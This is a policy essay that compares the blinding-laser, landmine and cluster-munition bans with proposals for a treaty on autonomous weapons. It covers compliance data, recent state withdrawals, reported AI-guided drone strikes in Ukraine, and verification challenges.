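State commitment has improved substantially, with 98 states now supporting a binding instrument. But the factors on the list are unweighted, and several overlap. For example, a weapon that armies find ineffective is unlikely to disrupt warfare. Landmines also show that the factors are not requirements. Most governments agreed to ban mines after armies had used them for decades, although China, Russia and the United States did not join. The factors may therefore be more useful for predicting whether military powers will accept a ban than whether other states can create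 one.

Crootof wanted autonomous weapons to be regulated. She thought that states might accept regulation even if they rejected a ban, as they had with nuclear weapons. She preferred a new framework convention with protocols on subjects such as accountability and proliferation. Failing that, she supported HRW's request for a formal group of experts in the CCW.

### Did the ban keep blinding lasers out of war?

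Crootof called Protocol IV by far the most successful ban on a new type of weapon, because no state had used permanently blinding lasers in armed conflict. HRW wrote only that the ban's stigma "may have contributed" to this record.

HRW's own research in 1995 suggests another cause, which is that the weapons had little military value. The United States had by some estimates spent more than $400 million on laser weapons without fully fielding one. It sent two systems to the Gulf War and used neither. After interviewing people closely involved in the programmes, HRW concluded that the weapons' military utility was "very limited". It judged that they would add little on a battlefield full of long-range guided weapons, and that their size, cost and unreliability were drawbacks in smaller operations. HRW was campaigning for a ban and had an interest in saying that armies would lose little by it.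 But Perry reportedly heard much the same from senior officers, few of whom thought blinding was a useful or appropriate way to fight.

Low military value doesn't fully explain the ban, because the army still planned to buy about 2,500 rifle-mounted lasers under a $275 million programme. On 5 October 1995, during the Vienna conference, the Pentagon ordered it to stop. Doswald-Beck reports that the reason given was that the programme did not fit with the prohibition on lasers intended to blind. HRW had warned that Perry's policy statement seemed crafted to protect this weapon. It objected particularly to the words "unenhanced vision", which limited the policy to lasers designed to blind people who were not looking through instruments such as binoculars, while the army described its laser as a device for disrupting enemy optics. Norinco appears to have withdrawn its laser too. The campaign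 and the negotiations thus seem to have stopped at least one real programme, at a time when few officers would defend it and no army yet depended on the weapon.

Lasers may have been used to blind people before the ban. A 1987 CIA report alleged that Soviet forces had deliberately done so in Afghanistan and in clashes with China in 1969. Laser Wars' *That Time the Soviet Union Allegedly Used Lasers to Blind Mujahideen Fighters* says ordinary range-finders probably explain the Afghan reports, but American military intelligence thought it "highly probable" that lasers had injured eyes in the Iran–Iraq war. HRW's claim in 2015 that nobody had produced the banned weapons is also doubtful. A month later, the Chinese army's newspaper reported updates to China's "blinding laser weapons", according to the Washington Free Beacon. The newspaper said the weapons could also damage night-vision equipment,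 and its report is not evidence that China used them on people.

### Applying the laser test to autonomous weapons

A treaty on autonomous weapons could borrow the phrase "specifically designed", but its effect would depend on the words that follow the phrase. A ban on weapons specifically designed to select and attack targets without human intervention would outlaw a warship's automatic missile-defence gun, which is designed to fire when its radar detects an incoming missile because a crew might be too slow. Yet the crew may exercise considerable control by switching the gun on only when they expect an attack, in waters they have checked, and against objects that move like missiles.

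If the treaty banned weapons specifically designed to attack people, the gun would be lawful, but a drone that searches an area for body heat or human shapes would not. If the manufacturer trained the same drone to recognise trucks, though, the army could say it was designed to attack vehicles, even though it would kill the drivers. This is the same problem as with the binoculars. The army could also load different software later.

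A design test can therefore identify some weapons made to target people, but it is a poor test of human control. Control also depends on where the army uses the weapon, for how long, and what the operator knows. A treaty that covers these matters has to regulate use as well as ban certain designs.

### From a preemptive ban to prohibitions and regulations

HRW's demands have moved in this direction. In November 2015, it urged states to ban fully autonomous weapons "before they reach the battlefield" (Human Rights Watch 2015). Five years later, its *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* described a treaty covering every weapon that selects and attacks targets using sensor data. States would have a general duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force. They would ban both weapons that inherently lack such control, for instance because machine learning makes their effects unpredictable,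 and weapons that select people using data such as weight, heat or sound. They would regulate all other systems to keep them under human control.

HRW also explained what control would involve. An operator should understand the weapon and its surroundings and have time to deliberate. The weapon should be predictable and allow a person to intervene after activation. The army should limit the weapon's targets, where it operates and for how long.

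In this proposal, blinding lasers became one precedent among many, and HRW acknowledged that they were "a narrower class of weapons". Its precedents for requiring human control included the Mine Ban Treaty, which bans mines that a victim sets off but not those that a soldier detonates by remote control. That is a closer analogy than lasers, because legality depends on whether a person decides when the weapon explodes. The proposed treaty's wider scope also partly answers Crootof's complaint that nobody had agreed where existing weapons end and "fully" autonomous ones begin, since a weapon just outside the ban would still have to meet the rules on control.

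Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025) contains the same two-part demand. On 1 September 2026, in Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), Bonnie Docherty welcomed a draft organised around prohibitions and regulations. She wanted the prohibitions to cover systems that target people, but said that such changes "can wait for negotiations". HRW has moved closer to Crootof's preference for regulation, although it still insists on a core of outright bans. The compromise is sensible because a purely preemptive treaty would barely address the weapons that armies have already begun to use.

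### What is left to preempt

There is growing but still limited evidence that weapons that find and attack targets unaided have been deployed. Software that only recommends targets does not count as evidence, and neither does a drone that steers itself to a target an operator has already selected.

In August 2025 the Snake Island Institute, a Ukrainian research group, still described Russian and Ukrainian systems as "primarily operator-driven". A year later Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, said Russia had begun using AI control in two types of drone during 2026 (Gwara Media, *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says*, 2026). He expected long-range Shahed drones to follow, because jamming would eventually make satellite navigation impossible.

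The clearest claim of an autonomous search comes from Oleksandr Kokhanovsky, a Ukrainian drone developer. *Вперше росіян на полі бою знищів український ШІ безпілотник* (Сизов, 2026) reports his account of a test near Bakhmut about two years earlier. He said the drones lost contact with their operators on entering an assigned area, searched it and chose what to attack. Ukrainian forces later found destroyed equipment and dead Russian soldiers there. This would meet HRW's definition, but the evidence is limited to the developer's account and what people found afterwards. Ukraine has not widely adopted the technology.

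The best-documented case is a Russian strike on 6 July 2026 that killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises an investigation by The New York Times, describes the drone as guided entirely by an experimental AI system. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) says that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had caused without a human in the loop. But The Insider, drawing on the same investigation, reports that operators had sent the drone to that petrol station and that the AI chose its target only on the final stretch. The drone failed to get round a building and exploded nearby. Its developers had reportedly trained it to recognise propane tanks, so a ban limited to weapons that target people might not have covered it.

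If these accounts are right, HRW can no longer achieve its original aim of a ban before autonomous weapons reach the battlefield. In June 2026 the ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* called the weapons "already a reality", but still cited Protocol IV as a model because states had banned blinding lasers before their use became widespread. Widespread use is a more accurate threshold for the precedent than first use, given the reports of laser injuries before 1995, and it leaves more time to ban autonomous weapons. States could still act before armies routinely use drones that hunt people, or before such drones spread to police forces and armed groups. The time may be short, though, because jamming gives both sides in Ukraine a practical reason to remove the operator, and armies never had a comparable reason to adopt blinding lasers.

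### Two precedents that pull apart

The conference that produced Protocol IV also set out to strengthen the rules on landmines, but according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, it completed only the laser protocol. The governments had to reach consensus, and they did so on blinding lasers, which few armies wanted, but not on landmines, which many were using.

HRW's strategy for autonomous weapons takes the idea of acting early from the laser ban, and the idea of proceeding without governments that object from the landmine and cluster munition treaties. But the laser ban included the major powers. Russia supported it in 1994, and China and the United States helped to negotiate the text. The Ottawa and Oslo treaties went ahead without several of those powers, but by then the weapons had injured thousands of people and campaigners could document the harm. None of these bans was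 both early and made without the countries developing the weapon.

The laser campaign also suggests a different strategy, persuading the government that objects. The United States went from sole opponent to supporter in less than eight months, after HRW exposed its programmes and members of Congress took up the issue. HRW had only one government to persuade, journalists and legislators could press the Pentagon, and the weapon had few defenders there. On autonomous weapons, HRW says India, Israel, Russia and the United States have most notably blocked negotiations. All four are investing in the weapons, and public pressure in the United States would not remove Russia's veto.

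## Whether a treaty restrains states that do not join

Even if Russia and the United States stay out of a treaty on autonomous weapons, HRW expects the stigma it creates to affect them. A clear ban makes violations easier to identify. When mines are banned, critics of a minefield need only show that an army laid it, rather than argue about where the army laid it and whom it expected to hit, as they must under the general laws of war. Researchers can then document each case and governments can condemn it. HRW believes this makes using, making or selling the weapon more politically damaging.

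The landmine and cluster munition treaties give members practical ways to apply such pressure. Members may not help anyone do what the treaties ban, so a non-member's army may be unable to use allied factories and ports for its weapons. The Convention on Cluster Munitions also obliges members to discourage other states from using cluster munitions. HRW works through member governments. For example, before the convention's review conference in September 2026, it urged members to condemn the production, sale, transfer and use of cluster munitions by other countries (Human Rights Watch, 2026).

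A ban can succeed in three ways: its members may obey it, other states may also avoid the weapon, and members may stay committed when they feel threatened. Campaigners tend to present the evidence for all three together. HRW's claim about stigma depends mainly on restraint by non-members, which compliance by members doesn't prove.

### What members have done

The International Human Rights Clinic counts 94 member states that have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled antipersonnel mines, and 32 that have finished clearing mines from their land. Forty-two member states have destroyed all the cluster munitions they declared, according to Mines Action Canada (2026). These figures come from the Landmine Monitor and the Cluster Munition Monitor, annual surveys by the campaigns for the two treaties. The campaigns have an interest in showing that the treaties work, but they also record the failures.

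| | Mine Ban Treaty | Convention on Cluster Munitions |
|---|---|---|
| Parties in 2022 | 164 | 110 |
| Parties in late 2026 | 162 | 112 |
| Withdrawals | 5 | 1 |
| Stockpiles destroyed by members | Over 55 million mines | 1.49 million munitions holding 179 million submunitions |
| Recent use by members | Ukraine | None confirmed |
| Recent use by other governments | Iran, Myanmar, North Korea, Russia | Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand, Ukraine |
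| People killed or injured in 2025 | 6,929, including by other explosive remnants | 1,063 |

The number of states in the Mine Ban Treaty has hardly changed since 2022, because the Marshall Islands, Tonga and Lebanon joined as Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland withdrew. The new members matter less militarily than those that left. The Marshall Islands, for example, has no army.

Compliance has been best with the convention on cluster munitions. Researchers have confirmed no use, production or transfer by any member since it joined, though they could not establish who used the weapons in May 2026 in northern Mali, which is a member. In August the US State Department notified Congress of a plan to send nearly 50,000 American-made cluster munitions from Türkiye to Ukraine. Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026) notes that a Bulgarian company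 would take part. Bulgaria belongs to the convention, so the plan may be a harder test of compliance.

Ukraine has clearly breached the Mine Ban Treaty. Landmine Monitor researchers said at a press conference that the Monitor has reported new use of antipersonnel mines by Ukrainian forces since 2022 (UNOG Newsroom, *UNIDIR Press conference*, 2025). There is also evidence that mines were recently laid on the border between Thailand and Cambodia, which are also members of the treaty.

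Casualty totals are a poor measure of either treaty's effect. The number of people killed or injured by mines and other explosive remnants rose by 10 percent in 2025, according to MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026), but half of these casualties were in Myanmar and Syria, which have never joined. In Syria, people returning home after the fall of the Assad government walked onto land already contaminated. The cluster munition figures are a better measure of current behaviour, because 946 of the 1,063 casualties came from attacks rather than remnants. All 946 were in Ukraine and Myanmar, which are outside the convention.

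### Restraint outside the treaties

About 35 countries remain outside the Mine Ban Treaty, and the latest Landmine Monitor found new mine use by the governments of only four. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) also reports use by armed groups in 12 countries. The small number of governments is weak evidence that stigma restrains states outside the treaty, because most of the others were not fighting a war in which mines would have helped them.

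Production is a better test, since countries make weapons in peacetime too. Eighteen countries have stopped making cluster munitions, and all but Argentina have joined the convention, according to UN News' *Ukraine records highest toll from cluster munitions for third year running* (2025). Another 18 still make them or reserve the right to, and none is a member. If stigma worked strongly on outsiders, more countries should have stopped production without joining, as Argentina did. The count may understate the effect, though, because a government that stops production under pressure may then join and no longer count as an outsider.

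States can reverse their restraint, as Israel did with cluster munitions. It announced in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had stopped producing them, but in September 2025 it signed a three-year contract to make them for the United States.

American policy is the main evidence for scholars who think a treaty can influence states that reject it. The political scientist Adam Bower argued in *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017) that the Mine Ban Treaty had affected American conduct even though the United States had not joined. In 2014 the Obama administration renounced antipersonnel mines everywhere except the Korean peninsula. The Trump administration dropped this policy in 2020 and the Biden administration restored it in 2022. In a commercial example, the last American maker of cluster munitions, Textron, stopped production in 2016 and told investors that the political climate had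 made it hard to get approval for foreign sales.

The treaty doesn't fully explain American restraint, some of which predates it. The United States last used antipersonnel mines on a large scale in the Gulf War of 1991 and banned their export in 1992, five years before the treaty existed. Campaigners had lobbied Congress for the export ban, so early stigma may help explain it.

The rival view is that states give up only weapons they can do without, and Crootof also lists military effectiveness as a factor. In 1996 fifteen retired American commanders, including Norman Schwarzkopf, publicly advised President Clinton that a landmine ban would be militarily responsible. The United States then kept an exception for Korea, where its serving generals thought mines mattered most. When Ukraine needed more weapons, the United States sent it cluster munitions in 2023 and decided in November 2024 to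 send antipersonnel mines, which Ukraine had promised under the Mine Ban Treaty never to use. In December 2025 the United States voted for the first time against the UN's annual resolution supporting the cluster munitions convention. Only Russia also voted against it, while 25 countries outside the convention voted in favour.

Stigma probably made a difference, since usefulness alone doesn't explain why Textron lost sales it wanted to make, or why successive presidents kept rewriting a policy on a weapon their forces seldom used. But it probably mattered mainly while the weapons were marginal to American plans. That is discouraging for a ban on autonomous weapons, because stigma would have to outweigh their value when communications are jammed.

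### When members feel threatened

On 6 March 2025, Lithuania became the first country to leave the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Forty-seven countries formally condemned its exit, according to a JURIST article reposted by Dadparvar (2025). Lithuania later left the Mine Ban Treaty too, as did Estonia, Finland, Latvia and Poland. Poland's withdrawal, the last of the five, took effect on 20 February 2026, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). The governments cited the "security situation in our region". All five countries are on or near Russia's border, and Russia has used mines widely in Ukraine.

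Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because under the Mine Ban Treaty, if a country is at war when its notice period ends, its withdrawal takes effect only after the war. In July 2025 it instead declared that it was suspending the treaty until the war ended. Canada, the UN and legal experts say the treaty does not allow this, since members promise never to use mines "under any circumstances". Human Rights Watch (2025) asked governments to condemn the withdrawals and reject the suspension. Ukrainian forces had reportedly been using mines for three years when Ukraine declared the suspension, so it was an attempt to excuse an existing breach.

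The Harvard clinic's guide of May 2026, based on interviews with fourteen campaigners, advises campaigns to respond to setbacks by presenting them as the decisions of particular governments and by publicising what the treaties have achieved. It also recommends spending less effort on diplomats in Geneva and New York and more on politicians and voters at home, working through national groups that understand local fears. Verity Coyle of HRW recalls older campaigners telling her that the movement's fortunes are "a wave and it will go up again".

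Lobbying in national capitals makes sense, because that is where governments decided to withdraw. Five neighbouring countries left for the same reason, which looks like a pattern, though Norway also borders Russia and has stayed. The guide cites a survey from February 2026 in which 68 percent of Europeans said their country was under threat. Its advice on presentation is less convincing. The guide's security argument, that a ban keeps a weapon out of an enemy's arsenal, is weak in Estonia when the enemy has not accepted the ban. Mark Hiznay, who edits the Landmine Monitor's work on ban policy, makes a different argument in a press release from the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor (2025), warning that if these countries use mines, clearing the land could take decades and enormous resources. That is a real drawback, but a government that fears invasion may accept it.

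The latest Landmine Monitor did not find any of the five states that left the Mine Ban Treaty using mines. They had destroyed their operational stockpiles as members, so they have to make or buy new mines before they can lay any.

### A mine and a software setting

An army might have 10,000 attack drones whose software recognises a vehicle, marks it on an operator's screen and waits for the operator to press a button. Changing one setting removes the wait, so that each drone searches an area by itself and attacks whatever it recognises as a target. The camera, processor and explosive are the same in both modes, but in the second mode the drone is an autonomous weapon.

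An inspector can count the mines in a depot and watch engineers destroy them. A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably let an army keep drones that can attack without an operator, because the army could still lawfully use them with one. An inspector could check the drones' software, but the army could change its settings an hour later or load a different version when war began. A country that wanted to abandon the ban would therefore face much less delay than Poland or Finland did with mines.

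Proving a violation after an attack is also harder with autonomous weapons than with mines. A mine in the ground is itself evidence, because its design lets the victim set it off. The Landmine Monitor has identified at least thirteen types of antipersonnel mine that Russia and Ukraine have used since February 2022. Some of its evidence comes from photographs that Russian forces posted online, which suggests that they did not much fear the stigma.

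The wreck of a drone shows less. Its memory may not survive the explosion, and even if it does, the software may show only that the drone could attack without approval, not that it did. A defender might have recorded radio signals between the drone and its operator, but a lack of signals proves little, since some piloted drones receive commands through a fibre-optic cable. The remaining evidence is the attacking army's own records.

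Physical evidence has limits too. In Mali, investigators identified cluster munitions but not who had fired them. With a drone, they may know who launched it and still not know whether anyone approved the target. An army can then deny a violation by claiming that an operator approved the target, and other governments, especially its allies, may hesitate to condemn it.

Stigma could still affect companies, because they have to describe what they sell. The Cluster Munition Monitor traced the planned Turkish transfer through a notice in the Congressional Record, and campaigners could look for contracts that require a drone to find targets without a data link. They could also use information from software suppliers, such as Anthropic's report on the Russian drone swarms. But if the stigma became strong, companies would have good reason to stop advertising this capability, and campaigners would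 lose some of their evidence.

### Verification, and rules that need less of it

The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a way to check that weapons were under human control in a 2013 working paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. An army would record the data behind each attack, including what the operator saw and the command to fire. It would keep the record secret but give a treaty body a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the record that changes if the record does. In a dispute, the army would hand over the record and inspectors would recalculate the code. A match would show that nobody had edited the record since the army submitted the hash.

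Time stamps could also show whether the operator had ten seconds or half a second to think, which matters if control has to be meaningful. But the code can't show that the original record was accurate. An army could use software to generate the approvals, or leave an attack out of the system. Inspectors would need other evidence, such as wreckage at a site where the army had registered no attack.

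The landmine and cluster munition treaties, HRW's precedents, have operated without routine inspections. Members report on their own compliance and enforce the rules through national law, while campaigners look for violations. Only about half of the cluster munition convention's members regularly file their annual updates. The system has still worked reasonably well because outsiders can find the weapons and their remains.

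A treaty on autonomous weapons could rely more on rules whose violation leaves visible traces. If it limited where and for how long a drone may search, a wreck far outside the permitted area would be evidence of a breach. It could also ban any weapon able to attack people without an operator's approval, even with that mode switched off. Investigators would then need to examine only a captured drone's software, not reconstruct what the operator did. An army could still keep the banned software on a server until it wanted to use it, but if a drone were found carrying it, the army could no longer defend itself by claiming that an operator had approved the attack.

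A treaty's requirements to keep records or remove software would bind only the states that join it. To accuse a state that had not joined, investigators would need captured drones, intercepted signals or a source inside its army.
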